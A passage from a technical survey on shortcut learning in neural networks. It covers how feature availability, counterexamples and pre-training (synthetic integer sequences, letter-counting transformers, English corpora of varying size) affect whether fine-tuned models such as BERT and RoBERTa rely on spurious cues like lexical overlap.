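The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. In one dataset, the simple feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy and each seven-band feature with 100%. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Averaging several networks or training them on adversarially altered inputs did not make them use the complex features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that simplicity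 bias still has no known generic solution. Its proposed method, which blocks learning along the dominant directions in the weights, did recover complex features in one difficult test.

Simplicity in this sense is a property of the data, so it is the same for every network, while extractability depends on the model and can change with pre-training. If simplicity alone decided the outcome, all of Chiang and Lee's models should have treated overlap in the same way, since they had the same architecture and QNLI training data. The from-scratch, Kannada, Nesting and Shuffle-4 models did fail alike on QNLI-Adv, but the English model did not.

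### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can get it from the input. Earlier work often mixed the two. Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden values, a core feature and a shortcut feature, and multiplied each by its own scaling factor before combining them into one input. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

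The researchers compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of the shortcut feature is reasonable when it carries information. The networks used the shortcut feature more than the optimal classifier did, and when it was available enough, they relied mainly on it even though the core feature was more predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was nearly absent in linear models.

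For networks with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type, they also derived a rule for which feature the network is more sensitive to. Let $a$ be a feature's scaling factor and $\mu$ the distance of its average from zero within each class, which increases with predictivity. Under their approximations, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut feature when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}$$

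A network can therefore rely more on a less reliable feature if that feature is more available. A feature that predicts the label 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The network relies more on the second if its scaling factor is more than 1.24 times that of the first. The derivation assumes a very wide network and replaces its exact behaviour with a simpler formula, so this threshold is a rough guide even for small networks and does not carry over to transformers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) has since proposed a way to measure availability in realistic datasets, where the scaling factors are not set by hand.

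Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, varied the difficulty of the spurious feature and kept the core feature the same. The bottom half of each image was the core feature, for example a picture of a coat or a dress. The top half was a second picture, which matched the label perfectly during training in both versions of the experiment. When the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than the clothing, blanking it out reduced the network's accuracy to 50.8%. When it showed an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than the clothing, accuracy was still 99.0% after blanking.

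Whether a feature is harmful can also depend on the model. In an example from Murali and colleagues, the position of a white patch in the image matches the label. An ordinary fully connected network can use the patch, but a network that ignores position cannot. Bell and colleagues likewise argue that the difficulty a spurious correlation causes depends on its strength and on how easily the model learns the spurious and intended features.

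These experiments provide the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked, but they mostly change the data rather than the starting weights, which are what pre-training changes. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier result that is more closely linked to pre-training. When two image features predicted the label equally well, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read out before training. In fine-tuning, the weights before training are the pre-trained weights.

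*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature in the literature, but identifies ease of learning as common to the existing definitions.

### How many examples justify a harder rule

Lovering and colleagues show that extractability and evidence both matter but do not quantify the trade-off between them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do so in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description uses a fixed number of bits, $L$, for the rule, plus additional bits for every label that the rule predicts imperfectly. If a rule wastes $D$ bits per example on average, the total for $N$ examples is $L + ND$ bits.

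A shortcut is cheap to describe but wastes bits on every example. The intended rule costs more to describe and wastes fewer. The two totals are equal when

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

The intended rule gives a shorter description than the shortcut only when there are more than $N^{*}$ examples. Counterexamples lower $N^{*}$ because they increase the number of extra bits needed to describe the data with the shortcut.

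Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ with the same kind of sequential coding that Lovering and colleagues used for extractability. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the digit's shape was the intended feature and its colour was the shortcut. In other versions, a complicated watermark revealed the label. Across all settings, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which networks switched. The networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump.

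The watermark experiments also show that more data does not always help. Networks first learned the digit shape, then switched to the watermark once there were enough examples to make memorising the patterns worthwhile. The watermark predicted the training labels better but would fail on images from a new source.

In a rough calculation from the MNLI counts, the shortcut leaves a total loss of 827 nats, or about 1,200 bits, on the pairs with full overlap. If these pairs were the only reason to learn the intended rule, it would be worth learning only if encoding it took less than about 1,200 bits more than encoding the shortcut. A model that begins with no English would have to fit a great deal of vocabulary and grammar into those extra bits. BERT should need far fewer, since it already represents subjects and objects and only has to connect them to the labels.

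Marty and colleagues suggest that one benefit of pre-training is that it supplies some of the information needed to specify the intended rule before fine-tuning begins. They did not test this, because they trained their own networks from random weights. A real network also may not find the shortest description within a few passes through the data.

### Token matching as a possible explanation

For QNLI, the spurious feature under this account is overlap between the question and the sentence, and the target feature is whether the sentence contains an answer. Pre-training on Flat and Nesting Parentheses plausibly teaches a model to match tokens, which is all it needs to measure overlap, but teaches it nothing about what English words mean.

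This suggests the hypothesis that pre-training Chiang and Lee's models on paired integers makes overlap easy to extract but leaves word meaning as hard to extract as before. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) would then fall, so the model should need more counterexamples before it stops relying on overlap. QNLI has almost no counterexamples in which the sentence repeats the whole question, so fine-tuning would do little to stop the model from accepting a copied question as its own answer.

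The number-sequence experiment gives some indirect support. Three of its four target features depend on whether two positions hold the same number, and those three were hard for the LSTM to learn. Detecting a match took hundreds of kilobits, compared with less than half a kilobit for detecting one particular number. So not every untrained network easily learns to match across a large vocabulary, and pre-training could make a real difference.

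But a transformer may have much less trouble than an LSTM, because self-attention compares positions directly. Chiang and Lee's model uses vectors with 512 entries. Two random vectors of this length are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically about ±0.04, while any vector has a similarity of 1 with itself. Identical tokens therefore stand out from the start, although the position signals add some noise. The model can match all 30,000 tokens by learning one general operation, but it has to learn their meanings more or less one by one.

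That would explain the main evidence against the hypothesis, that the from-scratch model also accepted nearly every copied question. McCoy and colleagues found similar evidence. Three of their four models had no pre-training comparable to BERT's, and these three also failed most HANS items that contradict the shortcuts. One of the three received a grammatical analysis of each sentence as part of its input, and it did better than the other two on some of these items. All three had the same training data, so the data contained some evidence against the shortcuts, and a model could use more of it when its input made grammatical structure easier to extract.

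Shuffle-4 is another problem for the hypothesis. Its sequences contain few repeated integers, and Chiang and Lee note that learning to find them would not help with the prediction task. Yet the Shuffle-4 model gained 9 points on QNLI and accepted nearly all the copies. To predict a hidden integer in a Shuffle-4 block, a model has to recognise which integers are close in value, so it may learn similar embeddings for them and attend to similar embeddings in general. A token is more similar to itself than to any other, so this could also help the model match identical tokens. But this explanation extends the hypothesis to almost any dataset in which tokens depend on each other, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

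The intended rule also involves matching. A model has to find "Jebe" in a sentence before it can check whether the sentence reports where he died. Pre-training on paired integers may therefore make the target feature easier to learn as well, which would be consistent with the Nesting model's large gain on ordinary QNLI. The ratio could then move in either direction.

The hypothesis is best understood as a claim about how many counterexamples a model needs, a number that Chiang and Lee never varied. No published study appears to have measured the extractability of overlap in models pre-trained on synthetic data. Researchers could measure it by training each model to separate high-overlap from low-overlap QNLI pairs, then to separate answers from non-answers among pairs with equal overlap, and dividing the first description length by the second. If the hypothesis is right, this ratio should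 be lower for the Flat and Nesting models than for the from-scratch model, and higher for the English model.

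## Experiments that plant a shortcut after synthetic pre-training

Chiang and Lee knew the rules behind their integer sequences, but they could not list every skill the models learned from them or every cue in the QNLI sentences. Experimenters who choose the pre-trained skill, the task and the spurious correlation can change one of these at a time and work out what each candidate rule predicts for every test item.

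Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, planted a shortcut after synthetic pre-training in small transformers that count letters. Researchers have less control when they study larger language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), for example, planted a correlation between sentence structure and subject area in fine-tuning data for OLMo-2 models of up to 13 billion parameters. Those models had already trained on natural text, so nobody can specify exactly what they could do before fine-tuning.

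### The counting task

The strings come from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules for rewriting symbols in which each rule has a probability. In a toy grammar, S could become "X Y" or "Y X", X could become "a Y" or "b c", and Y could become "b" or "c a", each with probability 1/2. Starting from S, a program could produce "X Y", then "a Y Y", then "a b Y", and then "a b c a", where it stops because only lowercase letters remain. This takes four choices, so the string has a probability of 1/16. A grammar of this kind could also produce nested integer pairs like Chiang and Lee's.

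Jain and colleagues used a larger grammar whose strings consist of the letters a, b and c. They took 250 letters from each string and put three tokens in front of them to specify the kind of task, the letter and how far back to look. A six-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters learned five kinds of task by next-token prediction, including finding the position of a letter and counting how often a letter occurs in the last 40 positions.

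The researchers varied how often each letter was the one to count. The table lists three of their mixtures, each with the model's accuracy at counting b before any fine-tuning.

| Model | Counts a | Counts b | Counts c | Accuracy on b after 50,000 steps | Accuracy on b after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 27.1% |
| 10% model | 90% | 10% | 0% | 15.8% | 99.9% |
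| 30% model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

All three models counted a almost perfectly, so they differed mainly in how well they counted b.

Fine-tuning then trained each model only to count b, for 10,000 steps of 96 strings each. By adding extra b's, the researchers made the count of b exactly one more than the count of a in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the strings. Take a string shortened to 12 letters:

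c b a b c a b b a c c c

It contains four b's and three a's. The intended rule, "count b", gives 4. The shortcut, "count a and add one", also gives 4, so a model could learn either rule from this string. Now change two of the b's to c's:

c b a c c a b c a c c c

The intended rule gives 2, but the shortcut still gives 4. In fine-tuning, the second string would be a counterexample.

Jain and colleagues tested every model on one set of strings where the correlation always holds and a diagnostic set where it never does. A model that always follows the shortcut should score 100% on the first set and 0% on the diagnostic set, and some of the models did.

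### Accuracy with and without the correlation

The next table shows accuracy at counting b after 200,000 steps of pre-training and 10,000 of fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 10⁻⁶, the lowest the researchers used. "Absent" and "present" indicate whether the test strings contain the correlation.

| Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | 0.1% model, absent | 0.1% model, present | 10% model, absent | 10% model, present | 30% model, absent | 30% model, present |
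|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8% | 29.2% | 99.5% | 84.6% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 30.5% | 99.7% | 73.9% | 100% |

When the fine-tuning strings contained the correlation, the 0.1% model did well only on test strings that also contained it. The 10% and 30% models scored above 99% on both test sets even when 80% of the fine-tuning strings supported the shortcut. They lost accuracy on the diagnostic set only when the correlation was perfect.

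The paper's text suggests that models learned to count b during fine-tuning, but its tables show the 10% and 30% models already at 99.9% before it began. These two models only had to keep using the intended rule.

Results for the 10% mixture also show that a model's skill at counting b before fine-tuning matters more than the mixture it was pre-trained on. After only 50,000 steps of pre-training, the 10% model counted b correctly 15.8% of the time. When fine-tuned on data with 80% correlated strings, it scored 98.9% on strings with the correlation and 12.3% on strings without it, much like the 0.1% model. With 200,000 steps of pre-training on the same mixture, it scored 99.6% with the correlation and 99.3% without it.

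Yet accuracy before fine-tuning does not fully predict how well a model resists the shortcut. The 30% model counted b with 99.7% accuracy after 50,000 pre-training steps and 99.9% after 200,000. After fine-tuning with a perfect correlation, it scored 30.0% on the diagnostic set with the shorter pre-training and 73.9% with the longer. Longer pre-training may have strengthened the skill even though accuracy, already near 100%, had little room to rise. The tables do not give the spread between runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

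### Larger updates and longer fine-tuning

The 0.1% model's failures depend on the learning rate. This table gives its accuracy on strings without the correlation, again after 10,000 steps.

| Fine-tuning strings with the correlation | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
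| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

With large enough updates and some counterexamples, even the 0.1% model learned to count b, but it learned the shortcut first. After 1,000 steps at the middle rate with 80% correlated strings, it scored 98.4% with the correlation and 6.1% without it, although it had already processed about 19,000 counterexamples. After 10,000 steps, the scores were 99.7% and 85.7%. This delay resembles the one Tu and colleagues found in BERT on HANS.

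Pre-training on b therefore reduced the fine-tuning a model needed to follow the intended rule, but models could also learn the rule without that pre-training. This fits the account in which the feature a model uses depends on both extractability and counterexamples.

Without counterexamples, larger updates instead lowered accuracy on the diagnostic set. The 30% model scored 99.9% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with a perfect correlation, it scored 73.9% at the lowest learning rate, 19.6% at the middle one and 16.0% at the highest, so fine-tuning replaced a rule that already worked.

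Jain and colleagues do not explain why this happened. One possibility is that the extra b's made the strings slightly unusual, so the model still made a few errors on them. At the lowest rate, it got 98.3% of the correlated test strings right after 1,000 steps. Training could reduce the remaining errors by making the model use the count of a, which it had practised more. When the two rules agree on every string, no example in the data would correct this.

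There is a similar theoretical result for networks without pre-training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network meant to learn exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. A simpler, spurious feature also correlates with the label. The paper proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when this correlation is as strong as possible, and describes how it competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it.

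### Relevant capabilities and wrappers

Jain and colleagues describe these outcomes in terms of *capabilities*, functions that a pre-trained model can already compute. Let $f(x)$ be the output of a capability on input $x$, and let $g$ be a change that fine-tuning adds on top. The fine-tuned model then computes

$$g(f(x))$$

A capability is *strongly relevant* if some such $g$ gives the right answer across the whole task. It is *weakly relevant* if $g$ gives the right answer on the fine-tuning data but not across the whole task. If the task is to count b's, the ability to count b's is strongly relevant, because $g$ can leave its output unchanged. The ability to count a's is weakly relevant when the correlation is perfect, because $f(x)$ is then the number of a's and $g(n) = n + 1$ gives the right answer on the fine-tuning data.

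Strictly, the definition covers only the 100% condition, because adding one gives the wrong answer for half of the strings in the 50% condition. The paper uses the terms more loosely, treating models that rarely counted b in pre-training as having a weakly relevant capability, whatever the share of correlated strings.

Fine-tuning can leave a weakly relevant capability in place and add a small transformation to its output, which the paper calls a *wrapper*. This is a claim about the network's internals, because a model could also get the same answers by overwriting its old counter with a new procedure.

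### Looking for the wrapper

To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers removed neurons from the fine-tuned 0.1% model, defining a neuron as one row of a weight matrix. The model has roughly 10,000 such rows. For each row, they multiplied the weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, counting "a"s. They then set the rows with the largest products to zero, because doing so should reduce that loss.

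After fine-tuning in the 100% condition at the lowest learning rate, the model's accuracy on the old task, counting a, fell from 100% to 2.3% on strings without the correlation. The model was presumably giving a count that was one too high. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the lost accuracy at low learning rates, and accuracy at counting b fell correspondingly.

The method selects neurons that interfere with counting a, so some improvement was to be expected. But removing only a handful of neurons was enough to restore the old behaviour, and the new behaviour disappeared as the old one returned. Both results support the wrapper explanation. Deleting so few neurons could not have brought the counter back if fine-tuning had erased it.

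The researchers also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the count of a from each layer's output. In models fine-tuned on data with the correlation, the probe could still predict the count, and its accuracy varied across layers much as it did in the original model. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in the 0.1% model at the middle learning rate. A probe cannot show that the model uses this information, but the pruning result suggests that it does.

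Retraining the models to count *a* gave further evidence that they had kept the skill. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps, and models with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. A comparison model that had previously learned to count only *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*.

Results from other models are mixed on whether shortcuts sit in a small part of the network. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, split the weight changes from fine-tuning into components and removed the smallest ones. This reduced reliance on shortcuts in three instruction-tuned language models on four datasets, with little loss of accuracy. On a dataset of online comments, the gap between groups of examples shrank by up to a factor of five. But *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that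 shortcuts in image networks involve both early layers, which mainly encoded the spurious feature, and later layers, which lost the intended one. A task that needs only "add one" may produce an unusually compact change in the weights.

### A counter written directly into the weights

The researchers had to infer how even the letter-counting models worked, so they repeated the experiment with Tracr, a library that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their program counted the letter a, so they knew the model's only skill and how it worked. They then fine-tuned the model to count b on data with the same kind of correlation.

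The compiled model could not count b before fine-tuning, but it could learn to. At a learning rate of 10⁻², it scored 97.0% on strings without the correlation when 80% of the fine-tuning strings had it, 39.3% when 90% did, and 0.2% when all did. At a learning rate of 10⁻¹, it scored 100% when 90% of the fine-tuning strings had the correlation, but only 0.7% when all did. These learning rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers used a different optimiser. Again, whether a few counterexamples were enough depended on how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights.

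The attention weights show that the original model attended only to a's. As the share of correlated strings rose, the fine-tuned model attended less to b's, and hardly at all when the correlation was perfect. After fine-tuning on correlated data, removing a single weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 points.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

None of the more recent studies repeats the counting design, but several test parts of it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used synthetic images in which the label was a shape and the texture usually matched it. A small image network trained in the ordinary way got 89.4% right when shape and texture matched and 5.6% when they conflicted. Training first on images with random textures raised accuracy on the conflicting images to 81.2% and changed accuracy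 on the others little. As with counting b, training on the intended rule before the correlation appeared made the network rely less on the shortcut. However, this first phase taught the target task itself, so it was much closer to the final task than integer sequences are to English.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports a similar effect in classifying photographs of dogs and cats when the animals' colour correlates with the label. A network without pre-training relied on colour, while one pre-trained on a collection that already included dogs and cats relied more on the animal itself.

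Pre-training alone can also lead a network to group inputs wrongly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) pre-trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello. They then fine-tuned them on small datasets that gave each board position a random label, so the labels contained no planted correlation. On new games, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Pre-training had required them to predict legal moves. In a parallel experiment, a transformer learned to predict simulated planetary orbits almost perfectly. After it was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

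These results suggest that pre-training can bias a model itself, rather than only providing neutral skills whose use depends on the fine-tuning labels. The labels made the count of "a" useful in the counting experiments, but they did not contribute to the bias towards legal moves in Othello.

Chance differences in pre-training also matter. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers on synthetic statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds and ended with similar pre-training losses.

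Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On a standard test of new examples of the same kind, median accuracy was 89%. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that did poorly on the mixed examples often scored as well on the standard test as models that did better.

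To find the cause, the researchers trained two poor models to match the internal vectors of a good one. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When the models were trained to match the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. So two models can behave almost identically before fine-tuning and still generalise differently because they represent the inputs differently. This could also explain why equally accurate counting models resisted the shortcut to different degrees.

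*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found a split between runs. It trained transformers from scratch on artificial English sentences whose question examples fit both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. With 80 seeds per setting, scores for the structural rule clustered at two levels. Many comparisons use only one pre-trained model, which could come from either cluster.

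The share of correlated examples also affects current language models. Tülu 3 adds "I hope it is correct" to certain mathematical answers, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this to the model's fine-tuning data. When the researchers removed the phrase from those data, the model never used it. Varying how many examples included the phrase also changed how often the model used it.

### What carries over to English tasks

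The ability of Chiang and Lee's Nesting model to match tokens plausibly plays the same role as the ability to count "a". It is a skill learned in pre-training that gives the right answer on many fine-tuning examples but isn't the intended rule. QNLI also resembles the 100% condition in that it has almost no counterexamples with complete overlap.

The strongly relevant condition has no such counterpart in Chiang and Lee's experiments. The counting models used the same letters, task tokens and operation in both stages, and the 30% model could already do the final task. Chiang and Lee's two stages had different vocabularies and tasks, and no integer sequence could teach a model to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Better mixtures of integers might make matching easier, but they could not teach the intended rule as practice with b did.

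The success of larger updates may not carry over either. A model that can count a can learn to count b by applying the same operation to a different letter. A model with no English would have to learn far more from the QNLI data, so it would probably need many more counterexamples.

The tables also lack a from-scratch model fine-tuned on the same strings. They show that the ability to count b protects a model from the shortcut, but not whether the ability to count a makes a model more likely to use the shortcut than it would be without any pre-training. This comparison matters most for QNLI, where the from-scratch model accepted nearly every copied question.

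## What pre-training on natural language adds

Chiang and Lee attribute their English model's resistance to copied questions to its knowledge of English semantics. Matched embeddings, practice on English word order or the amount of text could also explain why pre-training on English helps. Several studies, mostly of BERT and RoBERTa, have varied these factors separately and found that the benefit also depends on what the fine-tuning data contain.

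### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu and colleagues asked why pre-trained models do better than models trained from scratch on HANS but not on PAWS-QQP. The sentence pairs in HANS share all their words, and the question pairs in PAWS-QQP mostly reorder the same words. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI or QQP for up to 20 passes through the data. BERT's pre-training used 16 GB of text and RoBERTa's about 160 GB. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

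| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters as BERT-base, scored 8.9 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 11.6 points after pre-training on ten times as much text. RoBERTa's pre-training also differed in other settings, so the extra text may not explain the whole gain. Longer fine-tuning also helped, since BERT-base had scored only 53.8% in the original HANS study, which fine-tuned it for less time.

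The researchers suspected that these gains came from a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) To test this, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored close to 50%, no better than a model without pre-training. Removing the same number of examples at random caused no comparable drop.

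That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so non-entailment pairs that share most but not all of their words probably also count as evidence against the shortcut.

The from-scratch model had all of these pairs in its training data and still scored 49.9% on HANS. Pre-training let the model learn from the counterexamples, but they still had to be in the fine-tuning data. This fits the extractability account, in which a model needs fewer counterexamples when the intended feature is easier to extract. Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its fine-tuning data, although RoBERTa-large's performance dropped slightly less than the other models' as counterexamples were removed.

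The same mechanism explains why BERT's accuracy on HANS keeps rising after its accuracy on MNLI has levelled off. The researchers found that BERT's loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 passes through the training data to approach zero, much longer than its average loss did.

QQP has only 247 counterexamples of the kind that PAWS-QQP tests, and their grammar is harder to learn. That may be why even RoBERTa-large gained nothing on PAWS-QQP.

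### Multi-task learning as a remedy

Developers can add counterexamples to correct a shortcut, but they have to know the shortcut in advance. Tu and colleagues instead tried multi-task learning, training a model on several datasets at once with shared layers and a separate classifier for each dataset. They supplemented MNLI with QQP, PAWS and SNLI, and QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Main task and diagnostic set | BERT-base, one task | BERT-base, several tasks | RoBERTa-base, one task | RoBERTa-base, several tasks |
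|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | 36.1% | 45.9% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| QQP, tested on the Wikipedia part of PAWS | 46.9% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 57.7% |

Little of the improvement seems to come from the HANS data added to QQP, which could have taught the models directly that overlap is unreliable. Leaving out HANS lowered BERT's score on PAWS-QQP by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP itself lowered the score from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing either 228 random QQP examples or the 727 counterexamples in MNLI lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra tasks thus seem to have helped mainly by making BERT learn more from the few counterexamples in QQP.

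Some of the gain on PAWS-QQP may come simply from the models answering "not a paraphrase" more often, since that answer is right for about 69% of the pairs.

The HANS gains depended on which counterexamples MNLI contains. About 85% of its 727 counterexamples contradict only the general lexical overlap shortcut, not the narrower versions for unbroken stretches and complete grammatical units. Multi-task learning raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap items from 75.8% to 89.5%, but accuracy on the items for unbroken stretches barely changed, from 52.7% to 53.1%.

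Adding counterexamples for every possible cue is not a general solution either. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of exclusive-or, in which neither input predicts the label alone but the pair does. To stop the pair from predicting the label, a developer would have to add every example again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

### How much text it takes to favour grammar over surface cues

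In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the quantity of pre-training text. They pre-trained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of English, with three models for each amount. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

Their test, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), combines four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has it, but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, because its main verb is "purr". A surface feature might be whether the sentence contains "the". Both features fit every label in the fine-tuning data, but they conflict in the test data, where the linguistic feature determines the right answer.

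The *linguistic bias score* is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the right ones. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones, it is

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1.

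The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface feature. The next table shows how many counterexamples it took for models to generally switch to the linguistic feature.

| Words of pre-training text | Share of counterexamples at which models switched |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
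| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none needed |

In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, models could learn most of the linguistic features after little pre-training. But when the training data had no counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base used these features with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to favour them over surface features.

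The extractability account gives a slightly different explanation. A control task shows that a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples, but not how quickly it does so. More pre-training may keep making the feature easier to extract after the control score has reached its ceiling, and this may cause the preference.

The models also relied on some surface features more than others. Most ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured a cue based on capital letters.

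Chiang and Lee's English corpus had 118 million tokens, close to the amount used to pre-train the 100-million-word MSGS models. Those models still followed surface cues unless the training data contained dozens of counterexamples in every 10,000 examples. If overlap behaves like the MSGS features, the English corpus that Chiang and Lee compared with their synthetic data was too small to give much protection against relying on overlap.

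A model's architecture can evidently also help it reach a linguistic preference with far less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 10 million or 100 million words, MSGS scores were largely negative, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One entry, ELC-BERT, had high positive scores, sometimes well above those of the much larger Llama 2. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) lists its official MSGS scores as 29.4 with 10 million words and 47.2 with 100 million, so more text still helped.

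### Pre-training on shuffled English

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested how much word order contributes by pre-training RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled. Shuffling destroys most of the grammar but preserves which words occur together. They also pre-trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency in English, which removes the co-occurrence information too. They then fine-tuned all the models on text in normal order.

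| Pre-training data | QNLI | MNLI | SST-2 | PAWS, after fine-tuning on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in normal order | 92.5% | 86.1% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| English, words shuffled within sentences | 89.1% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Random words with English frequencies | 66.9% | 71.9% | 83.2% | 58.6% |
| None | 62.2% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 56.6% |

The model pre-trained on shuffled sentences got most of the benefit of pre-training on English. On QNLI, it gained 27 points over the from-scratch model, while the model pre-trained on random words gained 5. Knowing which words tend to occur together, one rough form of word meaning, therefore accounts for most of the gain on these tasks. A model could not learn this about English from integer sequences.

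The shuffled model scored 89.7% on PAWS after fine-tuning on PAWS training data, which contained thousands of pairs with the same words and different meanings. The score shows that the model could learn to use word order from labelled examples. Tu and colleagues and Chiang and Lee instead fine-tuned models on QQP and tested them on PAWS, and the 89.7% does not show that the shuffled model would have resisted the overlap shortcut in that setup.

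The GLUE tasks are also a weak test of word order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy on unshuffled QNLI and QQP items fell only slightly. In a more direct test, the models had to choose, without fine-tuning, the verb form that agrees with its subject when another noun stands between them. The ordinary model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the model pre-trained on shuffled text 59.0%. Guessing would give about 50%.

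Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order (*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, 2022). Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so fragments of the same word, such as "flight" and "less", stayed together. Shuffling a short sentence also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance. A simple classifier using vectors from the model trained on shuffled text identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model and 50% for one without position signals.

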